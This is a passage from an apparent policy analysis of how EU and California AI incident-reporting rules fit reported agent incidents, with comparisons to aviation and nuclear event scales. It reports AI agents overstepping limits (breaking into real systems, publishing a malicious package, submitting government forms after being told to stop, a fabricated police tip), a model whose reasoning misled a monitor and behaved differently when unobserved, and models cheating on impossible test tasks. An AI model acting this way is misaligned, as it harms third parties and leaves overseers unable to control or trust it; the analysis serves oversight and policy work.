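A Commission official disagreed. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official says the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

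This makes sense as policy, since the reason for exempting laboratories disappears once an experiment reaches somebody else's servers. The Act's wording supports the Commission less well. The exemption ends when a company places the model on the market, which is different from the model escaping. The exception for real-world tests doesn't fit well either, because the Act defines them as trials that gather data about how a system performs, and nobody at OpenAI planned a trial on Hugging Face.

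The Commission has an easier argument about GPT-5.6 Sol than about the research model, which was still at a pre-release stage. But the research model carried out most of the attack, and Constantin points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it. If OpenAI had tested only that model, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same attack, but the case for a mandatory report would have been considerably weaker. California's law is better here because its definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on release.

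### Two incidents that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems or the German wiki, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with the company.

The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days in May and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI says that its agents were doing harmless tasks and collecting public information, and that it could not confirm that they tried to exploit security flaws. A four-day suspension isn't irreversible, and having to delete unwanted files is more a nuisance than serious harm to property. Whether the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach depends on facts that OpenAI disputes.

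The wiki is easier to classify. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) places it below the threshold, and a forum full of agents' posts does not seem to involve any of the four harms.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty rather narrowly, because the only incident it reported is the most serious one known. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI reported that incident because it could not have kept it quiet. Hugging Face had published its own account of the attack on July 16. When OpenAI decided not to disclose the wiki takeover, nobody outside the company had yet connected the posts to it. Two or three incidents are too few to tell these explanations apart, but the duty is vague enough to allow for both.

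### The AI Office's questions

Since August 2, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluation of a model under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026).

On October 14, Euronews reported that the Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Euronews called this an investigation and the first test of the Act's limits, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In Dublin the same day, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, without naming any companies. Bot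 Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act.

"Investigation" may be too strong a word. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, published *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* on December 2. It dates the first requests to August 24 and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29 instead, and describes such requests as a preliminary tool used before formal proceedings. The requests also went to other developers of advanced models, and a second set asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. If the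 requests to OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the August batch, as the matching topics suggest, they were partly a general check on the industry. Hardwareluxx pointed out that the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty.

### The same events under both laws

The table compares California's test with Article 3(49) read on its own and with the Commission's wider reading, leaving aside the exemption for testing.

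| Event | California | Article 3(49) alone | Wider reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Unclear | Probably not | Yes |
| RubyGems | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on disputed facts |
| German wiki | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Theft of model weights, nobody hurt | No | Probably not | Yes |
| One death from a model's wrong medical advice | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

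The last row shows the effect of the European test having no minimum number of deaths. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover even the earlier example of 500 deaths from bad medical advice, whereas in the EU each of those deaths could be a serious incident, provided the company finds out about it. But California's threshold is lower for loss of control, which requires only "bodily injury", so an out-of-control agent that causes a bad bruise might be reportable there and not in the EU.

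Including indirect causation also helps in the medical case, because a doctor or patient usually acts between the model's answer and the harm. California's definition of catastrophic risk also covers contributing causes, but only for the listed kinds of conduct. The drawback of the European approach is that companies have to trace consequences far beyond the model's answer, and a developer seldom learns what happened to a patient.

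The Commission can change its guidance without new legislation, whereas California would need an amendment to change what its triggers cover. The Commission also refines the code in meetings with the signatories. At a meeting on July 17, the AI Office explained that analysis of how people actually use a model can form part of the monitoring a company must do after release, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. The account was published on August 3. A company that relies on this year's reading therefore has no assurance about next year's, and courts need not follow either.

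The biggest practical difference is in the powers of the office that receives the report. SB 53 has California's emergency office review reports but gives it no power to demand more information comparable to the AI Office's. The AI Office can keep requesting information, backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

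### More information or more uncertainty

Officials have so far received more information under the EU's looser test than under California's, at least about the worst incident. The Commission heard from OpenAI within days and later asked for more information than the company had volunteered. California's emergency office concluded that no report was due.

Article 3(49), whose four harms barely fit the event, probably didn't require OpenAI's report on its own. The code's five-day category and the prospect of an authority asking follow-up questions seem more likely to have prompted the report. OpenAI also had other reasons to notify the Commission, which was about to gain the power to fine it, and the news was already coming out. Anthropic briefed officials about its incidents too.

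Four months after the breach, lawyers still disagreed about whether the Act covered it, and nobody outside the Commission can tell whether OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident. Companies that want to comply can report anything doubtful, particularly since a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the uncertainty gives companies that would rather not report several respectable arguments for not doing so. Martino Lena complains that the AI Office has to enforce definitions it has little power over, because companies still partly set their own criteria for what is safe. This is less of a problem for serious incidents, because the Commission could publish its interpretation of "serious" for general-purpose models at any time.

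The public has learned much less than the officials. Regnier declined to describe the exchange with OpenAI, and the companies' answers to the AI Office are not public. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also notes that the European rules don't require an independent investigation. The independent investigation into the Hugging Face incident took place because OpenAI agreed to it. Other developers learned about the falsified command records from METR and Redwood Research, and EU officials did not share whatever OpenAI told them.

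## Technical failures that fit the legal categories badly

A legal definition can miss an incident because its wording leaves the event out, and a legislature or regulator can then rewrite it. A definition can also miss an incident because it depends on a fact that nobody can establish before the deadline, such as what a model believed. Rewriting helps much less with this problem. Most of the cases below involve both problems to some degree.

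### The record of 22 incidents

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, searched for public incidents in which an AI agent produced, or tried to produce, an effect its operator had not approved. The search covered January 2025 to September 26, 2026, and Bouke kept only the 22 incidents with a report from the developer, the tester or a government body. Only one happened in ordinary use. Of the rest, 12 took place during evaluations and six during a company's internal tests, while the other three began in training or evaluation environments with a route to public services.

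Bouke writes the chance that an agent escapes on a given attempt as e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries a forbidden action and b is the chance that its surroundings let the action succeed. An agent that tries a forbidden action in 40% of its attempts, behind a boundary that stops 95% of those actions, escapes in 2% of attempts. An agent that tries one in only 2% of attempts but faces no boundary escapes equally often. The first agent is much more worrying, but a law that counts escapes treats the two alike.

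In 19 of the 22 incidents, a supposedly isolated environment had an open route to the internet, so b was probably high. The reports almost never include the number of attempts that failed first, so a is unknown.

These counts cover only the incidents Bouke found, so they don't measure how often agents misbehave. They also rest on one person's reading, though a second reader recoded the incidents without seeing the first reader's answers. The two agreed in 86% of incidents on whether several agents were involved, in 77% on whether the agent stopped safely, and in only 55% on whether the assigned task was possible. Most of the disagreement about the task arose because companies hadn't said whether it was possible.

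### Models below the computing line

California's reporting duty applies only to frontier models, which take more than 10^26 operations to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, gives figures on how well Anthropic's models predict text, in reply to OpenAI's proposal that labs use this measure to limit their own pace. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

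The statutory count includes later fine-tuning, so a figure for the initial training alone would not have shown whether these models exceed the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company's count also includes the later stages. The two counts therefore cover roughly the same work, and most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under California law. The counts may still differ, since it is unclear, for instance, whether either includes the computing a developer uses to have a large model write training data for a smaller one.

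Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same post, guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below the frontier-model threshold, while the larger Mythos and Fable models may be above it. In one of the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July, Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. If Nesov is right, Anthropic would have had nothing to report under the loss-of-control trigger even if the deletion had injured someone, because Opus 4.7 was not a frontier model. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if even one of its models is above the threshold.

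McCandlish said Anthropic has recommended since June that the training compute threshold be lowered to 10^25 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. The EU already presumes that models trained with more compute than that pose systemic risk. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do.

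Lowering the computing threshold would help for a while. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would help for about two years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the same cut would help for about 15 months.

Replacing computing power with another single number would not be enough either. Kaplan compared models' text-prediction error with their scores on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had an error of 0.876 and scored 137, while its o3 had a higher error, 0.902, and scored 149. A limit based on error alone would have applied to the weaker model first. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability tests on the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company.

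IT之家 also reports that McCandlish said reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This seems to conflict with Arnold and Llerena, who describe both models as frontier models. Even with a lower threshold, the breach would not have met the harm requirements.

This mismatch is mostly a matter of wording. Well before any incident, a developer knows how much computing it used. Outsiders usually don't, because developers keep the number secret from competitors, but a regulator could require them to disclose it.

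### Unauthorized acts with little harm

During testing, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, without hacking anything. The department did not process the applications because all of them were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

Accounts differ on when the applications were sent. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2026. The 2025 date would place most of the applications before SB 53 took effect, but the August 2026 date would mean that agents sent them after July 23, when Anthropic had begun reviewing transcripts for this kind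 of problem.

On either date, the applications meet none of California's triggers. They injured nobody, damaged no property and did not involve stolen weights. If the model deceived anyone, it was the State Department, and the deception trigger applies only when a model deceives its developer. None of the EU's four harms seems to fit either.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases without naming the organizations affected, and calls their real-world impact "minimal". Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives more detail. In one case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. In another, testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step, but it submitted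 the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it, and Mythos 5 obtained public data that a state agency normally charges for.

The federal government treated the cases as more serious than their harm would suggest. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit, called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told AI companies they must notify the parties affected by such incidents. Unlike the state laws, this requirement does not depend on injury. The unit named no penalty, as PJ Media points out, so it is unclear what happens to a company that ignores the requirement.

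Reports of harmless acts are worth having because harm depends partly on luck. Bouke cites an experiment in which a model tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. A law that requires reports only after damage would cover at most three of those runs, and probably none. In the visa application case, the test environment failed to keep the agents away from the real site, and officials didn't process requests from nonexistent travelers only because the forms had gaps.

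Better wording would fix most of this. A trigger for unauthorized acts on someone else's system, regardless of damage, would have covered the visa applications, and staff can check the facts in a transcript within hours of finding it. But a loosely worded trigger would cover too many incidents. For example, it would include several Claude models' use of free link-shortening services to get around a length limit in one of their own tools.

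### Tests run by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute, not Anthropic, ran the July test of Claude Mythos 5 that went wrong. According to Bouke, the institute had set up the task so that it wrongly appeared unsolvable to the agents. Several agents then continued instead of stopping, and acted against real people and organizations.

Google's Gemini was involved in a similar incident in May, during an evaluation by Irregular, an outside laboratory. The model got into real systems three times, through a combination of open internet access, exposed credentials and a test target that was confused with a real one. Each time, it stopped once it recognized that the target was real. Bouke grades the evidence for this case as only medium, but if the account is right, Gemini behaved better than most of the agents on the list. The Opus 4.7 break-in and one by Meta's Muse Spark also happened during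 Irregular's evaluations.

SB 53 requires only frontier developers to report incidents. A laboratory that only tests other companies' models is not a frontier developer, so Irregular would have had no duty to report even if someone had been hurt. Google would have had that duty, but its 15 days would have started only when it discovered the incident, which might depend on when Irregular told it. If three developers each filed a report, an official reading them separately might not notice that all three incidents came from the same place.

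The deception trigger has a narrower gap. It would not cover a model that misled the UK institute's staff to get past the institute's monitoring, because it applies only when a model deceives its developer and subverts its developer's controls. The definition of catastrophic risk is better drafted on this point because it covers a model that evades the control of its "developer or user", and a tester is arguably a user. Adding "or user" to the trigger would close most of the gap.

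It can also be unclear who was at fault. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the misconfiguration behind its July disclosures to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), describes the incidents as a malfunction of the AI system caused by misconfiguration. That description attributes the failure to both the model and its surroundings, which may be the most accurate account.

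So far the developers have dealt with this by agreement. Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to commit to certain practices. A statute could go further and require testers to tell the developer, or the state, within a few days. Testers have the logs, so they would have the facts in time. The objection is that a small laboratory might stop testing dangerous models if testing them brought legal duties, and independent tests are too scarce to lose many. California also has little power over a British government body, although the UK institute published an account of its incident without California requiring it.

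### Late discovery and uncertain attribution

On June 18, during an evaluation, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Bouke, OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on August 11, and disclosed it publicly 44 days after that, on September 24.

If the event had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 26, 69 days after the agent reached the portal. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on August 14, after 57 days. The shorter deadline would have required a report 12 days sooner, but it would not have reduced the 54 days that passed before either deadline started to run.

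Other cases took as long or longer to find. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide, but the department's spam filter caught it. Anthropic did not find the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August, while it was assembling transcripts for METR.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
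| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI agent at the Australian portal | June 18 | August 11 | 54 days |
| Haiku 4.5's false police tip | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip on October 7, nine days after finding it. The department called the delay "unacceptable", though most of it passed before anyone at the company knew there was something to report.

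Attribution is harder still. The victim can see that somebody got in, and the developer has logs of what its agents did, but nobody may connect the two, or not until days later, as in the breach of Hugging Face. The research laboratory Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that it could only presume were OpenAI's, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. If OpenAI has not searched its logs for that attack, it has not discovered the attack in the statute's terms.

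People may disagree about what happened even after an incident is disclosed. Bouke's sources on the Australian case include an article in The Record, dated the day after OpenAI's disclosure and headlined "Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal". A visitor log might contain much the same entry whether an agent read a page it should not have been able to reach or broke in to read it.

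Changing the law's wording would help only a little. A law could count the reporting deadline from when a company should have found the incident, which would at least remove the incentive not to look. But Anthropic was looking, and its first search still missed the January break-in. Deadlines won't ensure timely reports until developers can search their own records reliably.

### Several agents and several models

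California's triggers refer to a frontier model in the singular, but seven of Bouke's 22 incidents involved several agents. In all seven, the agents shared information through a channel nobody had meant to give them, such as an abandoned wiki, a file-hosting site or an internal store of software packages.

The singular wording matters mainly when the agents run on different models, since a court would probably treat the conduct of copies of one model as that model's conduct. Suppose a company runs 300 agents in a water plant, 20 using a frontier model to plan the work and 280 using a small, cheap model to carry it out. The agents start acting on a plan that no person approved, and one of those using the small model opens the wrong valve and injures a worker. The frontier model's developer can argue that its model only wrote a message. The small model is below the computing threshold, so its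 conduct doesn't count. If the two models come from different companies, each may lack the logs it needs to tell whether its model caused the injury.

Groups of agents also make it harder to judge beforehand whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". Suppose one agent has a 0.1% chance of escaping during a test. If 700 agents run independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.999^700, or about 50%. But agents that share a model and a task are not independent. The chance could be as low as 0.1% if they always escape together, or as high as 70% if no two ever escape in the same test. If agents pass discoveries to one another, each agent's chance of escaping may also change.

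Experiments could narrow this range, but few researchers have run them. Of the 102 safety evaluations that Bouke examined along with the incidents, 15 clearly involved several agents. A developer that relies on single-agent tests may honestly conclude that the risk is immaterial and underestimate it by a factor of several hundred.

It would be easy to redraft the triggers to cover one or more models acting together, at least one of them a frontier model, but establishing which agent caused what takes time. In the breach of Hugging Face, removing any one agent would probably have changed very little, because hundreds of others were working on the same problem. METR and Redwood Research published their account of how the agents worked together on August 26, more than five weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. A trigger that required only that the group as a whole caused harm would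 avoid most of that work, at least for the first report.

### Deception without provable intent

The most troubling of the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

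Anthropic largely accepted these statements at first, but later ran experiments to test them. Researchers restarted the model partway through the episode and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognize that it came from a real system. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. Its internal activity provided weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

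It is unclear whether this counts as deception of the developer under California's fourth trigger. It may, because the statements were false, the model's actions were consistent with knowing they were false, and the statements would have defeated a safeguard. When Anthropic later ran the transcript through a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. However, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. It describes the problem as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. People do this too, and we don't usually call them liars if they believe their own excuses.

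The trigger requires "deceptive techniques" that the model uses "to subvert" controls, which seems to mean that the model must have acted with some purpose. Anthropic had complete access to the model and the transcripts, but its evidence on what the model believed was still weak when it published its revised view on September 9. That was 41 days after its first report, so fifteen days would not have been enough to establish the model's purpose.

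The false police tip in Philadelphia was written in the voice of a witness. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the line "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic thinks that Claude was only producing example content for a task about web pages, but says it may revise this view. Claude's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information and did not mention submitting forms. If the tip had got past the spam filter, detectives could have lost days on it, whatever Claude had intended.

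Models that recognize tests add to the uncertainty. Anthropic's alignment science blog notes that a model may behave differently if it recognizes an evaluation, and that a model's failure to mention a test is far from enough to rule out that it recognized one. When the company recreated the Mythos 5 episode, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. But the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true this time. The results therefore don't show how often they would do the same on the real internet. SB 53's exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception doesn't help with such cases, because it depends on what the developer designed the test to do, not on how the model interpreted it.

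Staff probably won't be able to establish what a model believed within any deadline short enough to be useful, so a definition that depends on the model's beliefs will mostly lead to disputes. Drafters could avoid the question of intent by asking whether the model produced a false statement or record that a person or a monitor relied on, or would have relied on. Staff can usually establish that in days. This test would also cover ordinary mistakes, so it would need another filter, perhaps that the model was acting outside its permissions at the time.

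### Agents that tried to stop

The January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 fits the legal categories worst. The model tried to abandon its task with a command meant for that, but the command did not work because testers had set up the environment incorrectly. According to Bouke, it tried to give up seven more times. It then broke into third parties' systems.

This model at first asked to stop, and the test software gave it no way to, so the statutory phrase "evading the control" does not describe its initial behavior. "Loss of control" is closer, but it suggests that people were trying to keep control, when only the model was trying to end the run. California's report form has no question about whether an agent could stop or tried to.

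Developers often leave this out of their own accounts as well. In 13 of the 22 accounts, they state that the agent continued when it might have stopped or asked for help, and five accounts don't mention stopping. Of the 102 evaluations, 58 did not record safe stops, and six grouped them with failures. Only 26 treated a safe stop as a full result in its own right. Seventy-nine did not distinguish an agent that failed from one that ran out of attempts.

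The difference matters most when a task is impossible, as it was in at least six of the incidents. If an agent has a 2% chance of escaping and a 2% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, and can keep trying indefinitely, its chance of eventually escaping is 2/(2 + 2), or 50%. If its chance of stopping is 18% instead, its chance of escaping falls to 2/(2 + 18), or 10%. If it never stops and nobody stops it, it is certain to escape eventually. A test that ends after ten attempts would show much less of this gap, because the 2% and 18% agents would escape in about 17% and 9% of runs.

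The numbers in that example are invented, but some real evidence supports the same point. In ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one group of tasks. When researchers let it flag a task for a human, it cheated on 9%. Bouke calculated from OpenAI's figures that agents in the ExploitGym runs were about 47 times as likely to discuss a task on their message board if no model had ever solved it. That ratio compares tasks rather than attempts, so it does not show how quickly the danger grew as agents kept trying.

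California's deception trigger requires a material *increase* in catastrophic risk, so applying it requires a baseline. None of the 102 evaluations has enough published data to estimate how likely an agent is to escape, stop or finish at each attempt. A developer would therefore have no earlier rate to use in showing that an incident had, or had not, raised the risk. Redrafting the trigger would not provide that rate, but the software that runs a test could log every blocked attempt and every request to stop with almost no extra work.

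## How other industries define reportable events

Aviation and nuclear regulators have classified accidents for decades, and events nobody had planned for have tested their definitions. US officials have spent more than four years trying to define a reportable cyberattack.

### Near misses in aviation

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets out how countries investigate air accidents. It defines an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing. For a crewed aircraft, the event must happen between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off, according to the text quoted in *Definition of Accident & Serious Incident* (2023), a position paper by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation.

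In aviation, a serious incident is a near miss. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's air accident investigators (BAAI), defines it as an incident whose circumstances indicate that "an accident nearly occurred". A note adds that a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result. Two airliners passing ten metres apart and landing safely would therefore count as a serious incident, whereas under SB 53 an event that injures no one is usually not reportable.

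The British government's *Definition of aircraft accident and serious incident* uses the phrase "a high probability of an accident" instead. The change probably originated at a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for Annex 13. ICAO's *Accident Investigation and Prevention (AIG) Divisional Meeting (2008)* (2008) lists an amendment to the definition among its recommendations.

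Neither wording gives a number, so investigators have to use judgment. Hong Kong's air accident investigation authority, the AAIA, starts with the most credible way the incident could have become an accident. It then considers how effective the remaining defences were. If few or no defences remained, it may find that an accident was highly probable.

The component terms are much more exact. An injury counts as serious if it requires a hospital stay of more than 48 hours that begins within seven days of the injury. Most broken bones also count, but not simple fractures of the fingers, toes or nose. ICAO counts an injury as fatal only if the victim dies within 30 days of the accident, a limit it sets purely to keep statistics uniform. SB 53 has no such limit, so two developers could count the victims of the same accident differently.

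The thirteenth edition of ICAO's annex replaced all earlier ones on November 28, 2024, according to *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024). Over many revisions, ICAO has kept the distinction between accidents and serious incidents but changed the details to cover new technology such as drones. A note reproduced by the aviation safety site SKYbrary limits drone investigations to drones with an officially approved design or operation. A crash by an unapproved prototype could fall outside the annex, much as an AI model under test may fall outside the EU's AI Act.

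A near miss leaves no wreckage and the crew may be the only witnesses, so it is hard to know how many go unreported. Annex 13 gives crews somewhat less reason to keep quiet. The Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka's *Aircraft Accident and Incidents* states that identifying causes "does not imply the assignment of fault" or any finding of liability.

### The nuclear scale and Fukushima

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) grades events from 0 to 7. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes Level 0 events as having no safety significance, Levels 1 to 3 as incidents and Levels 4 to 7 as accidents. Slides by the International Atomic Energy Agency list three criteria: radiation doses and releases, the impact inside the site, and failures in safety provisions. The third criterion measures how close an event came to causing harm, so an event can be rated above 0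 even if the plant releases no radioactive material.

Experts designed the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) for power plants in 1990, and the IAEA later extended it to other nuclear facilities, radiation sources and transport. The IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009) combined the accumulated guidance and replaced earlier editions. The industry took part in that revision through a working group, according to World Nuclear News' *Event scale revised for further clarity*.

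*Nuclear Disaster*, by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, notes that each country rates its own nuclear events. France rates several hundred events a year at Level 0, according to *INES scale*, a guide by the French regulator, ASNR. These events provide a useful record of small failures, and there are few enough for a national regulator to read about them.

The scale worked less well in its hardest case, the Fukushima accident. After the tsunami of March 11, 2011, Japanese officials rated the problems at the Fukushima Daiichi and Daini plants separately, giving eight ratings in all, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011). Dalton (2011), in *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*, reported provisional ratings of Level 5 for the reactor damage at Daiichi and Level 3 for the loss of cooling water in a spent fuel pool. On April 12, officials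 combined the three damaged reactors into one event and raised its rating to Level 7, which only Chernobyl had reached before.

KUNC's *Fukushima vs. Chernobyl Still Not Equal* (2011) attributes the higher rating to new data on radiation released in the first days of the crisis, not to a sudden worsening at the plant. Officials put the release at about 370,000 terabecquerels. Level 7 starts at several tens of thousands, so the accident would still have been Level 7 even if the new estimate had been three times too high. The problem was that officials took a month to get the estimate.

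Critics had already disputed the rating. In March, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* argued for Level 6, citing the explosions, the contamination and the scale of the countermeasures. Greenpeace scientists went further and counted three Level 7 events, according to the magazine GOOD. Whether there was one Level 7 event or three depends partly on how events are counted, and the same question arises under SB 53 when forty cyberattacks exploit one software flaw.

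The late change also confused the public. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*, people wondered whether the accident was getting worse and whether it was now as dangerous as Chernobyl. Fukushima had released roughly a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl, but both accidents were rated Level 7 because that level has no upper limit.

*INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications* (Dalton, 2012) reports that the IAEA's deputy head, Denis Flory, told a conference in May 2012 that INES had not fulfilled its role as a communications tool at Fukushima. The agency then added guidance for severe accidents that are still unfolding. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* (2014) also advises against using a rating to decide on an emergency response, because responders have to act early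 and ratings are based on what has already happened.

Officials corrected themselves again in 2013, when they raised the rating of a radioactive water leak at Fukushima from Level 1 to Level 3, according to *Fukushima Leak's 'Level 3' Rating* (Kiger, 2013). In both cases they changed an event's rating but not the definitions of the levels. The terms kept their meaning fairly well, although the first ratings were unreliable.

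### Why Three Mile Island was not "extraordinary"

The Price-Anderson Act governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. If the NRC declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", people who sue no longer have to prove that the plant's operator was negligent, but they must still prove their losses and what caused them. The designation affects compensation rather than reporting, but it is one of the clearest examples of a fixed legal test for a serious accident.

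To declare an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the NRC has to find both a substantial release of radiation outside the plant and substantial damage there. eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, the current regulation, sets numerical thresholds for each. For example, a whole-body dose above 20 rems (a unit of radiation dose) counts as a substantial release. Five deaths or hospitalisations within 30 days, or $5 million in total damage, count as substantial damage. If the NRC lacks the information to decide within a week, it publishes a notice. If another 90 days pass without a decision or an extension, the event counts as not extraordinary.

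On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Some nearby residents left their homes, and the accident alarmed the country. The NRC's *In the Matter of Whether the Accident at the Three Mile Island* (1980) conceded that the accident was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance" but found that it did not meet the legal test.

The release was far too small to meet the regulation's dose thresholds. NRC staff thought the highest dose anyone actually received was probably about 75 millirem, less than 1/250 of the whole-body threshold. But the regulation also covers doses that people "could have" received, so the staff also estimated doses for a hypothetical person who always moved to the most radioactive spot outside the plant. Most of those doses were about a tenth of the thresholds, and the closest was about a quarter of its threshold.

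Although the test used numeric thresholds, people still disagreed about whose dose to calculate. Lawyers for local residents proposed a different hypothetical person, a child who stayed at the plant's boundary, downwind, through 43 days of iodine releases. They argued that this child's thyroid dose would reach the threshold. The NRC rejected the scenario as unrealistic. It also said it treated the thresholds as a guide to what "substantial" meant, because measurements and estimates are uncertain.

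The damage test was harder to apply because its drafters had pictured a sudden, large release and assumed that serious damage outside a plant would almost always come with one. Three Mile Island instead had severe damage inside the plant, an evacuation and very little radiation outside. The NRC said that this made an explicit finding on damage almost impossible, and it didn't make one. By 2000, insurers and others had paid out more than $70 million, mostly for evacuation costs. The regulation sets the threshold at $5 million and counts the cost of appropriate measures to avoid exposure, so the accident would probably have passed the damage test if the NRC had made a finding.

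In 1980 the NRC wrote that its criteria needed reconsidering. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had already petitioned for new ones. In 1985 the NRC proposed three options. Two would have lowered the whole-body threshold to 5 rems, and the third would have removed the separate finding on damage. Ten commenters took a position on changing the criteria, and eight of them opposed it. Those eight represented about 21 organisations, including many power companies. The NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) withdrew the proposal and denied the petition, 21 years after Public Citizen had filed it. The NRC had come to think that experts could estimate damage in time, and that a test's difficulty was no reason to change it.

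The numbers have not changed since 1968. Five million dollars then was worth more than $40 million today, so inflation has made the damage test much easier to meet without any official decision to relax it. SB 53's $1 billion threshold has the same weakness.

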